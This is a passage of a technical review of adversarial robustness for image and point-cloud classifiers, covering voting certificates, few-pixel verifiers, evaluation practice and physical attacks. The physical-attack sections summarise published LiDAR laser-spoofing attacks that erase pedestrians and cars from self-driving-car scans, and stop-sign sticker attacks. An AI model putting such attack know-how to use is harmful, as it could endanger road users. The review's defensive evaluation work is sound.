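At larger budgets, inputs that survive the attacks may still not be robust. GRS tests about 10,000 versions of an image, while there are about $6 \times 10^{59}$ ways to change 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image to extreme colours. Unless the attacks test every version, a classifier could be right on all the tested versions and wrong on an untested one.

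Trained networks are not built to defeat a particular list of attacks, so one could try to estimate how many errors the attacks have missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If two attacks miss breakable images independently, and the first alone breaks $b$ images, the second alone breaks $c$, and both break $m$, then both miss about $bc/m$ breakable images.

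This method can be tested on the sTRADES network. GRS broke 100 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 33 that GRS missed. The network's accuracy on unchanged images is 89.8%, so about 537 of the 2,000 images were broken by both attacks. The formula predicts about $100 \times 33 / 537 \approx 6$ further breakable images, which would lower the combined accuracy under both attacks from 56.3% to 56.0%. But small patches within the same budget lowered accuracy to 46.7%, or about 190 further images. The patch test may have used other images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The estimate fails because GRS and the ensemble are not independent, as both are poor at finding solid blocks of changed pixels.

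The remaining uncertainty also affects comparisons between classifiers. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve, so the new defence will still score lower under that ensemble. But both curves are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and a different attack might lower the older one much further. If attacks leave defence A at 60% accuracy and defence B at 40%, A's worst-case accuracy could still be 10% and B's 35%. To show that A is more robust, an evaluator needs a proof that A's worst-case accuracy is above 40%.

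## Certificates: proofs that no small change succeeds

A correct certificate holds against every attack within the budget, including those that nobody has tried yet. One way to produce a certificate is to build a new classifier that takes a vote among many partial views of the input, so that a few edits change only a few votes. The other is to analyse an existing network directly, which takes much more computation and so far works only for small networks and changes to a few pixels.

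### PointCert: one vote per group of points

PointCert, the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues, turns any point-cloud classifier (the *base classifier*) into a voting ensemble:

1. Write each point's coordinates as a string and compute its hash, a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. Divide the hash by $m$. The remainder is the number of the point's group.
2. Run the base classifier on each non-empty group separately.
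3. Count the labels. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The main experiments use the hash function MD5 and $m$ = 400 groups on clouds of 10,000 points, so each group has about 25 points. A cloud has no order, so the hash has to use a point's coordinates rather than its position in a list. The whole procedure is deterministic, including the tie rule.

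Adding or deleting a point affects one group. Moving a point can affect two, the group it leaves and the group it enters. Let $\tau$ be 1 for additions and deletions, and 2 for moves or any mixture of edits. Then $k$ edits affect at most $\tau k$ groups. Let $M_y$ be the number of votes for the winning label $y$, and $M_l$ the number for another label $l$. At worst, every affected group switches from $y$ to $l$, so $y$ still wins if

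$$M_y - \tau k \;\ge\; M_l + \tau k, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k \;\le\; \frac{M_y - M_l}{2\tau}$$

The certified number of changes is the largest whole number $k$ that satisfies this for every other label. If $l$ comes before $y$ in the list, $y$ loses ties, so the lead in the formula shrinks by one vote.

Suppose 300 groups vote "chair", 60 vote "sofa" and the other 40 are split among other labels. "Chair" leads by 240 votes. Each deletion reduces the lead by at most 2 and each move by at most 4, so the prediction is certified against 120 deletions or 60 moves. That many edits could tie the vote at 180 each, so if "sofa" wins ties, the certified numbers are 119 and 59.

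The proof allows for any choice of groups. An attacker who knows the hash function can pick coordinates that put a new point into a particular group, but this doesn't weaken the certificate.

### What "tight" assumes

Zhang and colleagues also prove that their certificate is tight. For any vote count, they construct a base classifier that produces those votes and a cloud that changes the ensemble's label with one edit more than the certified number. In this construction, every edit flips the vote of each group it touches.

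The theorem therefore concerns all possible base classifiers, including ones that react to every edit. "Tight" means that no one can certify more changes from the vote counts alone. The ensemble in the example might still survive 121 deletions. To break it with that many, an attacker would need about 120 groups in which deleting one of the 25 points turns a vote for "chair" into a vote for "sofa". A real PointNet may have few such groups, so the smallest damaging removal could be much larger than 121.

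### Accuracy, number of groups and cost

On ModelNet40, PointCert has a certified accuracy of 79% when an attacker can add, delete or move up to 50 points in any combination. By the formula, the correct label must lead by about 200 of the 400 votes on each certified object. If the attacker can only delete points, the same lead certifies the object against up to 100 deletions.

These budgets are only 0.5% and 1% of the points in the cloud. Even a unanimous vote of 400 groups certifies a prediction against at most 100 moved points or 200 deleted ones. The certificate therefore can't cover the removal of a quarter of the points, at which Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search cut PointNet's accuracy to 17.9%.

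Zhang and colleagues show accuracy on intact clouds only as the start of a plotted curve. It must be at least 79%, since certified accuracy never rises with the budget. Using fewer groups raises accuracy on intact clouds, because each group has more points and is easier to recognise. But it also lowers the maximum number of moves the vote can certify, which would be 25 with 100 groups.

The base classifier gives the best results when it is trained on groups of 25 points, because a network trained on whole clouds classifies such small groups poorly. A user who can't retrain the network can put a second network in front of it to fill in the missing surface, which gives intermediate results. Replacing PointNet with DGCNN makes little difference. A cruder hash based on the average of a point's coordinates lowers certified accuracy, because it produces groups of less even size.

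Classifying one cloud takes less than 0.51 seconds, even with 400 votes, because each point belongs to only one group and the base classifier processes it only once.

### PointGuard: votes from random subsamples

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses overlapping random samples instead of fixed groups. The ensemble repeatedly draws $s$ of a cloud's $n$ points and counts the base classifier's label for each sample as a vote. In the standard setting, $s$ is 16 and $n$ is 2,048, so each vote comes from a cloud with more than 99% of its points randomly removed. The share of correct votes therefore measures the base classifier's average-case robustness, and the method turns it into a worst-case guarantee for the ensemble.

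Let $p_y$ be the probability that a random subsample gets the winning label, and $p_e$ the probability for the runner-up. The share of subsamples that include at least one of $k$ particular points is

$$q_k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-k}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

If an attacker deletes those $k$ points, these subsamples disappear. At worst all of them voted for $y$, so $y$ still wins if $q_k < p_y - p_e$. If the attacker moves the points instead, an equal share of new subsamples replaces them. At worst all of these vote for the runner-up, so the condition becomes $q_k < (p_y - p_e)/2$.

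For 30 moved points, $q_k$ is 21%, so the winning label must lead by more than 42 percentage points. PointGuard has a certified accuracy of 69.7% at this budget on ModelNet40, while an attack reduces the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%.

Liu and colleagues also set PointGuard's certified accuracy beside the accuracy of DUP-Net under a deletion attack:

| Points deleted | Lead needed for a certificate | PointGuard, certified | DUP-Net, under one attack |
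|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 points | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 55 points | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 | 71 points | 53.5% | 57.7% |

PointGuard's figures hold against every possible deletion, and they are only three to four percentage points below DUP-Net's scores against a single attack. At 512 deletions, a quarter of the cloud, the correct label would need a lead of more than 99 percentage points, so a useful certified accuracy is unlikely.

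### Guarantees with an error probability

There are too many subsamples to try them all, so PointGuard draws 10,000 and computes a lower confidence bound for $p_y$ and an upper one for $p_e$. These bounds are wrong with a probability of at most 0.0001 per cloud, in which case the certificate may be false. If the bounds overlap, the method abstains.

This allows at most 0.25 false certificates on average over the 2,468 test objects of ModelNet40, too few to affect the accuracy figures, and up to 3.6 over an hour of laser scans at ten per second. A false certificate causes harm only if an attacker also finds the damaging change. But Zhang and colleagues consider such a guarantee insufficient for security-critical systems that classify point clouds constantly, and PointCert avoids the problem entirely.

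Fixing the random seed makes PointGuard deterministic, but it then certifies much less, because one added point can, at worst, alter every subsample. In PointCert, an added point alters only one group.

### Why the comparison shows 79% against 0%

At 50 arbitrary changes, Zhang and colleagues report 79% for PointCert and 0% for both PointGuard and *randomized smoothing*, which takes a vote over copies of the cloud with random noise added to every coordinate. The two zeros result mostly from the settings and the mathematics, and are weak evidence of how hard the ensembles are to fool.

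For PointGuard, the comparison uses subsamples of 256 points from clouds of 10,000. With 50 moved points, 73% of the subsamples include at least one of them. The condition requires this share to be less than half of the lead. The lead can't exceed 100%, so PointGuard couldn't certify 50 moved points even with a unanimous vote. In this setting it can certify at most 26 moved points.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably chose a subsample size of 256 so that both methods would have similar accuracy on intact clouds. They add that very small subsamples let PointGuard withstand more changes but make it much less accurate on intact clouds. Liu and colleagues, however, found that subsamples of 16 reduced PointGuard's accuracy only a little on clouds of 2,048 points. Their 69.7% also covers moves of 1.5% of the points, three times the share in PointCert's 79%. PointCert did better in its own test, but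 the size of its advantage depends heavily on the settings.

Randomized smoothing certifies a total displacement, not a number of points. If a copy with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gets the winning label with probability $p$, the standard certificate covers every displacement shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the same formula as the distance to a flat boundary in the theory section. Both studies convert this length into a number of points. Two points in a ModelNet40 cloud are at most $2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$ apart, so moving $k$ points arbitrarily can produce a total displacement of up to $3.46\sqrt{k}$.

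With the noise of 0.25 used in the comparison, certifying robustness to even one arbitrary move would require the base classifier to assign other labels to fewer than about one in $10^{43}$ noisy copies. No feasible number of samples could establish that, so randomized smoothing would score 0% here with any base classifier, however robust.

### Randomized ablation of pixels

Levine and Feizi applied the voting idea to images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2020). Their ensemble keeps a random set of pixels, replaces all others with a special value for "missing", and takes the most common label over many such sets. The number of pixels is fixed, so the relevant edit is a changed pixel, and $q_k$ has the same formula as in PointGuard.

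If each vote is based on 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, changing ten pixels affects 39.5% of the votes. An image whose votes are nearly unanimous could therefore be certified against any change to ten pixels. The limit is 13 pixels, because changing 14 affects more than half of the votes. Using fewer pixels per vote raises this limit but makes each vote less accurate.

A tighter proof can also certify more pixels from the same votes. Suppose 60% of votes go to "cat", 10% to "dog" and the rest to other labels. A simple proof requires "cat" to keep more than half of all votes, so it tolerates changes to less than 10% of them and certifies two pixels. A proof that also uses the runner-up's share tolerates changes to less than 25% and certifies five. Jia and colleagues published an "almost tight" certificate in 2022, meaning it comes close to the most that anyone can prove without assumptions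 about the base classifier. It also covers a classifier's top few labels. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to point clouds, it performed about as well as PointGuard and worse than PointCert.

Similar votes work for text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words and adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the input.

### Exact verification of a few pixels

A second group of methods checks an ordinary network without adding a vote. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 16 billion sets of four pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. The pixels in each set can take any brightness, so a verifier can't try every image, but it can compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every brightness at once.

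Calzone (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) reduces the number of sets to check by using larger blocks of pixels. If no change to a block of 30 pixels can alter the label, neither can a change to any four pixels in it. Every set of $k$ pixels only has to lie inside at least one block. For example, with seven pixels and $k$ = 2, seven well-chosen blocks of three cover all 21 pairs.

For each block, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct label's margin. If the bound is positive, the block is safe. Otherwise, the verifier splits it into smaller blocks that together cover the same sets of $k$ pixels. If a block of only $k$ pixels still fails, an exact but slow solver either proves it safe or returns a misclassified image. Given enough time, the method settles every case, but Calzone often failed to finish within five hours at $k = 5$.

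Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, used finite geometry to find smaller coverings. Their verifier, CoVerD, was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone on robust images at $k$ = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at $k$ = 5. In one run at $k$ = 4, it began with 292,561 blocks of about 34 pixels each. It checked 659,326 blocks in total, including those created by splitting, which is about 1/24,000 of the number of four-pixel sets. The run took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics cards and did not use the exact solver. CoVerD also verified some images at $k$ = 6, which had not been attempted with Calzone.

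### Progress in 2025 and 2026

CoVerD computes its bounds as if all pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker may change only $k$ of them. Suppose the margin is 1.0, $k = 2$, and the five pixels in a block could lower the margin by up to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 1.5, which is more than the margin, so CoVerD's bound can't prove the block safe. Counting only the two largest drops gives 0.9, which is less than the margin and proves the block safe.

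Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) use bounds of this tighter kind in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*. They compute bounds over the convex hull of the images with at most $k$ changed pixels, which is the smallest convex set that contains those images. A linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the images themselves. Using these bounds made the leading verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

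*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) also changes how the verifier divides the problem. In the earlier methods, a block has to contain all $k$ changed pixels, but FocusBranch can specify some of them and leave the rest open. At $k$ = 5, for example, it may check whether the label is safe when pixel 17 and any four others change. A digit image needs only 784 such checks, one per pixel, and if all of them succeed, the proof is complete. Where the bounds fail, the method specifies a second pixel, and so on. It samples some cases beforehand to estimate which way of dividing the problem will be fastest.

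Deng and colleagues report that FocusBranch verifies 86.6% of cases at $k$ = 5, but these cases exclude images for which an attack had already found a damaging change. Certified accuracy, computed on all 100 images for each of 11 networks, averages 58.3%.

The excluded images also give an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The next table combines the two bounds for four of the networks, assuming that the cases also exclude images the network misclassified before any change. A single number means the two bounds are equal, so it is the exact worst-case accuracy on those 100 images, in percent. Fashion-MNIST is like MNIST but shows clothing instead of digits.

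| Network | Intact | $k$ = 3 | $k$ = 4 | $k$ = 5 | $k$ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 94 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 55–62 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,000 neurons | 99 | 91 | 81–82 | 47–68 | 13–59 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,024 neurons, trained against sparse changes | 100 | 94 | 87–88 | 70–79 | 38–68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 4,504 neurons | 86 | 68 | 54–60 | 32–54 | 4–47 |

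For the first network, the σ-zero attack found every breakable image up to $k$ = 5. σ-zero did badly in the previous section on a network with misleading gradients, but here the bounds match up to $k$ = 5, which proves that the attack missed no errors in that range. At $k$ = 6 the bounds differ, mainly because more proofs run out of time.

The networks are tiny by current standards. The largest has 34,688 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tested it only at $k$ = 3, as did the developers of the earlier verifiers. FocusBranch verified eight of ten images on it, taking 13 minutes each on average. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, it verified four of ten images at $k$ = 3. Of the other six, the network misclassified one before any change, known attacks succeeded on four, and one remained undecided. A ResNet-18, the standard CIFAR-10 network in the attack studies, has about 557,000 neurons,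 and those studies use budgets of up to 20 pixels, so exact verification is still far from settling their results.

### Certificates for total displacement

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) proposes FreqCert, a certificate that, like randomized smoothing, limits the total displacement of all points rather than the number of points changed. FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours and uses the resulting graph to split the object's shape into components, from coarse form to fine detail. It then draws 32 overlapping subsets of 128 points, each emphasizing different components, and takes a vote among their predicted classes. On ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points, the reported certified accuracy stays above zero up to a total displacement of about 0.12.

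Within that budget, an attacker could move every point by 0.00375 or a single point by 0.12, but could not move one point to the other side of the object. With PointCert, a budget of 50 easily covers that distant move but not a tiny shift of all 10,000 points. Such a shift would change every point's coordinates, and therefore its hash, and scatter the points into new groups. The vote would probably stay similar, because the new groups would also be nearly random samples of the object, but the certificate does not cover this.

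FreqCert's numbers are also less reliable than those of the other methods, because its published proof has two gaps. One step requires $2x + x^2$ to be smaller than $x/2$ for a positive $x$, which is impossible because $2x$ alone is larger than $x/2$. The other gap is the inference that a slice keeps its label if its points stay in the same slice. The points have still moved, and the base classifier may react to their new positions. Unless someone repairs both steps, the figures up to 0.12 are not a proven lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The ensemble also did well when Zhou and colleagues tested it with attacks, but those results are empirical and don't establish such a bound.

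### Which classifier the proof covers

A voting certificate applies to the ensemble, not to its base classifier, so PointCert's 79% does not bound the worst-case accuracy of a PointNet that takes the whole cloud as input. Zhang and colleagues found that adding or moving one of 10,000 points could greatly reduce the accuracy of an undefended network. The ensemble resists such changes because they leave the inputs to at least 398 of its 400 votes unchanged.

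PointCert's figure and the 17.9% from Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search concern different classifiers, budgets and cloud sizes, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. PointCert's proof covers only the classifier that takes a vote, so it guarantees nothing for someone who deploys PointNet alone. Few-pixel verifiers don't have this limitation, since they check the network itself.

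### Low scores from weak proofs

Deng and colleagues' comparison shows that a crude proof method can greatly understate robustness. With 30 minutes per image, CoVerD verified one of 600 images at $k$ = 5 on six fully connected networks. The version with tighter bounds verified 179, and FocusBranch verified 367.

The networks and images were the same each time, so the rise in certified accuracy from 0.2% to 61.2% did not reflect a change in robustness. From CoVerD's 0.2% alone, these networks could have seemed extremely fragile, although at least 61.2% of the images were safe from every five-pixel change.

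## Physical tests with sensors and real objects

The searches and proofs described so far all concern changes to a data file. In a real scan, a point goes missing only if something prevents the scanner from recording it. LiDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars, sends out pulses in a regular grid of directions and measures distance by the time each pulse takes to return. A lamp post, for example, blocks the pulses from reaching anything behind it. An attacker can also aim a second laser at the scanner so that false signals hide the true ones.

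Most physical trials with LiDAR test object detectors rather than classifiers. A detector locates objects in a whole scene and can miss one, whereas a classifier receives a point cloud of a single object and always gives it a label.

### Points removed from live scans

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, used laser light to make a Velodyne VLP-16, a scanner with 16 rows of beams, record false returns very close to itself. The scanner and the driving software automatically discard such returns, and the true points from the same directions are lost with them. Indoors, from 2.5 m away, the attack removed every point in a sector up to about 45° wide, or roughly 3,600 points per rotation. Removing a 6° sector was enough to erase all of the about 120 points on a traffic cone 2 m from the scanner.

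In an outdoor test, the scanner was on a stationary car while a pedestrian walked past 4 m ahead. All of the pedestrian's points vanished inside the affected sector, and Autoware, an open-source driving system, no longer detected an obstacle there. With the car moving towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, the success rate was 92.7% for removing at least 90% of the cone's points and 83.6% for removing all of them. These rates measure whether the points were removed, not whether a network made an error. The trials covered distances of up to 10 m, and the effect weakened with distance and in daylight.

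Newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses or give them a "fingerprint", mainly to avoid interference from other scanners. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, notes that these features make some earlier attack methods much harder to use. However, *WIP* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), a work-in-progress paper, reported a method for newer sensors that removed more than 72% of the points in a 10 × 10 m area and made real vehicles disappear. Their full study, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), covered nine scanners and found that key assumptions behind the earlier attacks held only for the VLP-16.

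These tests used stationary or slow targets. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested attacks at road speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. On three commercial scanners, they removed over 96% of the points within a window 20° wide and 16° high. Against a car driving at 60 km/h, removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, its braking distance at that speed. In a separate removal test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware failed to detect a car-sized object and crashed into a mock car. According to the project's website, they ran that test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, so the crash doesn't show what would happen at 60 km/h.

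Attacks on newer LiDAR sensors do more than delete points. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), one of the most effective leaves the affected part of the scan close to random noise, which counts as modification in this field. A certificate against deletions does not cover this attack, and a certificate against moved points would have to allow for changes to nearly every point in the affected part.

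None of these trials targeted individual points. Cao and colleagues widened the sector in steps of about 100 points, whereas Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search fooled PointNet by deleting 26 or 32 chosen points. The trials show that a whole region of a scan can vanish, which also affects classifiers because they depend on the same sensors. The success rates can't be applied to classifiers, because most count missing points or missed detections, and no classifier can recognize an object without any points.

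Large gaps in the data are also easy to notice. Cao and colleagues proposed a check based on horizontal direction that detected every attack in their test data and correctly passed 99.98% of normal cases. They didn't report how it performs against an attacker who tries to evade it. Still, the check shows that a system can respond to missing data without a more robust classifier.

### Removal in recorded and simulated scans

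Cao and colleagues also used software to delete sectors from recorded KITTI scans. AVOD, a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera, found 80% of pedestrians in the intact data, 36% when a 2° sector was deleted and 4% when a 4° sector was deleted. A 4° sector hides many of these pedestrians completely, because they were 6 to 28 m away and a person 60 cm wide spans about 6° at 6 m and just over 1° at 28 m. The fall to 4% therefore does not show that detectors fail when half of a person is missing, although Cao and colleagues describe 4° as half the angle needed to remove a pedestrian.

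In a driving simulator, the same team assumed that the attack removed every point in the chosen sector. Simulated cars hit obstacles even when these were hidden for only 40% of the route. The simulation shows how missing points affect driving, but the claim that an attack can remove them rests on the physical trials.

An object can also hide another by adding points to the scan. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) cites an 80% success rate for a specially shaped object that hides a whole car from a detector when placed on its roof. In the original experiment, Tu and colleagues added the object to recorded scans by computer. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, argues that lasers, specially shaped objects and ordinary objects in the right places can all produce the same false points. If so, a digital test need not specify which method an attacker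 would use, but someone still has to show that at least one method can produce the change.

Two recent testing frameworks leave that step out. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) edits scans from CARLA, a driving simulator. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) edits both CARLA scans and real KITTI recordings, and its tool can attack a network through a small web interface without having the network installed in it. In both papers, the removal search is a variant of the gradient ranking described earlier, with ten rounds of deletions.

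The next table gives the results of Gkillas and colleagues for two detectors, SECOND and PointPillars. Each result is the detector's mean average precision, a standard detection score, as a percentage of its value on intact scans.

| Detector | Scans | 0.5% of points removed | 1.0% removed | 1.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | KITTI | 83.2% | 74.2% | 68.0% |
| PointPillars | KITTI | 80.3% | 62.1% | 57.4% |
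| SECOND | CARLA | 95.3% | 91.8% | 85.3% |
| PointPillars | CARLA | 90.0% | 85.2% | 80.0% |

These budgets are larger than they look because the percentages refer to the whole scan. A full rotation of the VLP-16 yields at most 28,800 points, so 1% is 288 points, more than twice as many as the traffic cone had at 2 m. Scanners with 64 rows, like those in the table, produce several times more. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues show an example in which removing 1% of a scan effectively erased an object. A search that removes points from only one object can delete most of it, so 1% of a scan is a much larger budget than 1% of a ModelNet40 cloud.

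The two papers appear to use the same 3,000 simulated frames. Their results for SECOND are identical at 0.5% and 1%, but at 1.5% the earlier paper reports 88.75% and the later one 85.32%, and neither explains the difference.

Gkillas and colleagues also attacked LENet, a network that labels every part of a scan. Its score for overlap with the correct regions fell from 64.7 to 38.3 under a white-box search and to 19.5 under a black-box search with the same limit on the size of each change. The white-box search therefore missed much of the possible damage, so it did not give an upper bound on the risk, as the paper claims white-box attacks do.

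### Stickers and patches in front of a camera

In the best-known camera trial, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A sign classifier labelled it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a round sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster.

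These stickers cover solid areas. If a stop sign 75 cm wide fills a 32×32 image, each pixel covers a square about 2.3 cm wide. As the car approaches, a mark of that size shifts between pixels, blurs and changes brightness. A sticker therefore has to work across many positions and lighting conditions, but a search on a single stored image does not test this variation. The results for 10 or 20 freely chosen pixels do not show that 10 or 20 dots on a real sign would have the same effect.

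An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. Lu and colleagues (2017) tested two standard detectors on images of the modified stop signs and found that they still recognised them. Eykholt's team later produced stickers that did fool a detector, so the earlier attack failed because it was designed to fool a classifier, not because detectors are generally immune.

Attacks face further obstacles in complete products. Security Boulevard summarises tests of commercial traffic-sign recognition systems in which some attacks reached 100% success against one function but did not work in general. One reason was that the systems store the locations of signs they have detected. A sticker that hides a sign for a few frames may therefore have no effect, even though a test of the classifier alone would count each of those frames as an error.

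### Do real attackers need small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that the usual threat models describe almost no real attacker. More than fifty defence papers assumed that the attacker is given a random input and can make only a small change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing case. For example, someone who wants cars to ignore a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Wind also knocks signs down, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

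They also criticize budgets that limit the number of changes. They accept such a budget in earlier work on spam, where it had a realistic justification, but not for malware, whose creators can rewrite as much of a program as they like, provided it still works.

They also tested a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel in images of handwritten digits. No known attack had broken it within that limit. Changing only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing random lines across the digits also fooled it, in a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the network.

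The laser trials largely support Gilmer and colleagues, because the attackers removed 90% or more of an object when they could, rather than only the smallest damaging set of points. The laser light is invisible to people, which may matter to an attacker, but it greatly changes the data. A limit on the number of edited points therefore does not capture whether an attack is hidden from people.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of its argument. The paper treats a higher error rate on ordinary test inputs as a loss of security, because an attacker can submit inputs until the model misclassifies one. Goodfellow replies that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than how easy they are to find and repeat, so a rare error that a search finds every time can be more useful than a common one that nobody can predict.

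One proposal is to weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attacks will occur. In the example given, a defended network is the better choice only if attackers of the assumed type are present at least 7.1% of the time. This threshold follows from the network gaining about 13 times as much accuracy under attack as it loses on ordinary inputs. The laser and sticker trials show that certain attacks are possible, but they do not measure how often anyone will attempt them, so they cannot be used to set the weights.

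Worst-case tests can also be useful when there is no attacker. If an object keeps its correct label after every removal of up to $k$ points, it also keeps that label after any natural loss of up to $k$ points, however rare. This reasoning is sound, but $k$ has to be large enough to cover the losses that occur in practice. PointCert's certificates cover the loss of at most 2% of the points, while a parked car can hide half of a pedestrian. A low worst-case score also does not mean that natural failures are common, as the random tests on PointNet show.

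Worst-case tests can also show what a classifier relies on. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a reason to study small changes, and Goodfellow adds that such basic research may later help security. The stop-sign trial gives this view some physical support, since a weakness found by a search on a network persisted on a real road. The laser trials provide no comparable check for point removal, because they removed whole sectors and did not use a search on a classifier to choose the points.

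### Contiguous occlusion and arbitrary removal

Lamp posts and lasers both remove points that are next to each other as seen from the scanner. Suppose an object fills a grid of 10×10 directions, with one point in each, and up to 25 points can be removed. There are more than $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose those points freely, but only 2,432 if they must form a single filled rectangle in the grid.

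Each of these rectangles is also one of the arbitrary removals, so

$$\mathrm{Worst}_{\text{any}}(k) \;\le\; \mathrm{Worst}_{\text{block}}(k)$$

where the left side allows any removal of up to $k$ points and the right side only rectangles of up to $k$ points. The difference can be large. If a classifier errs only when the four corner points are all missing, an attacker who can choose any points needs a budget of 4. The only rectangle that contains all four corners is the whole object, so for a single occluder the minimal change is 100.

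If the points whose removal does the most damage lie side by side, the worst sector removal may be as harmful as the worst arbitrary removal. This could be common in practice, because Zheng and colleagues' search could remove points anywhere, yet the points it removed formed clusters. Measuring the difference would require testing both kinds of removal on the same classifier and objects. Cao and colleagues did not compare sectors with arbitrary removals, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska compared their search only with random loss.

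The inequality applies to the true worst cases, but the results of particular searches may not follow it. In the pixel tests described earlier, small patches did more damage than the changes found by searches that could alter any pixels.

An evaluator can often test every case of contiguous removal. If a laser removes points from all rows of a scan, only the choice of columns varies. At the VLP-16's spacing of 0.2°, an object 8° wide fills 40 columns, which contain 820 runs of adjacent columns. At the 1,000 clouds per second reported for PointNet, testing all 820 runs takes less than a second per object and gives the exact worst case for a single gap. Allowing two separate gaps adds 101,270 combinations, which take less than two minutes to test.

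## What a robustness report should state

No published standard yet specifies which numbers a robustness report must contain. Existing guidance covers part of this, and known reporting failures show what else readers need.

### Existing guidance

The most detailed advice is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), written by researchers who had broken many published defences. It recommends stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, reporting accuracy on intact inputs, and plotting accuracy against the attacker's budget. It also recommends designing attacks for the specific defence, combining their results input by input, and listing their settings.

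They also want evaluators to release code and trained weights. When three researchers re-examined nine defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. Some useless defences probably satisfy every item, and one of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not. The checklist also suits attacks that change every pixel slightly better than attacks that change only a few pixels. It recommends starting with attacks for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, so an evaluator who limits the number of changed points or pixels has to choose other attacks.

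RobustBench, the public ranking of defended image classifiers, requires each entry to have gradients that are generally not zero, to give the same answer each time for the same input, and to run no optimisation loop while classifying. These requirements make the ranking's fixed set of attacks more reliable. They also exclude PointGuard, which votes over random subsamples, so a classifier with a strong certificate can be ineligible. RobustBench began with rankings for $\ell_\infty$ changes, $\ell_2$ changes and common corruptions, none of which limits the number of changed pixels.

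The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. The taxonomy provides shared terms, such as *evasion attack* for changing an input to fool a trained classifier, and sorts attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. An evaluator can use it to describe a threat model, but it does not prescribe which robustness figures to report.

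The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes its first part as a "highly generic" overview of assessment methods. That part defines robustness as keeping the same level of performance under any circumstances. No useful classifier could meet this definition if it were taken literally, because "any circumstances" includes replacing the whole input. The second part covers formal methods, which include the exact pixel verifiers. A third part, still in development when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, should add tests and metrics.

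### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the article gives no metrics or thresholds. It leaves the detail to standards and acknowledges that agreed benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking.

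The article treats deliberately misleading inputs under cybersecurity, separately from errors and faults, so a provider needs evidence for both duties. Random tests are mainly relevant to the duty on errors and faults, and attacks and certificates to the one on cybersecurity.

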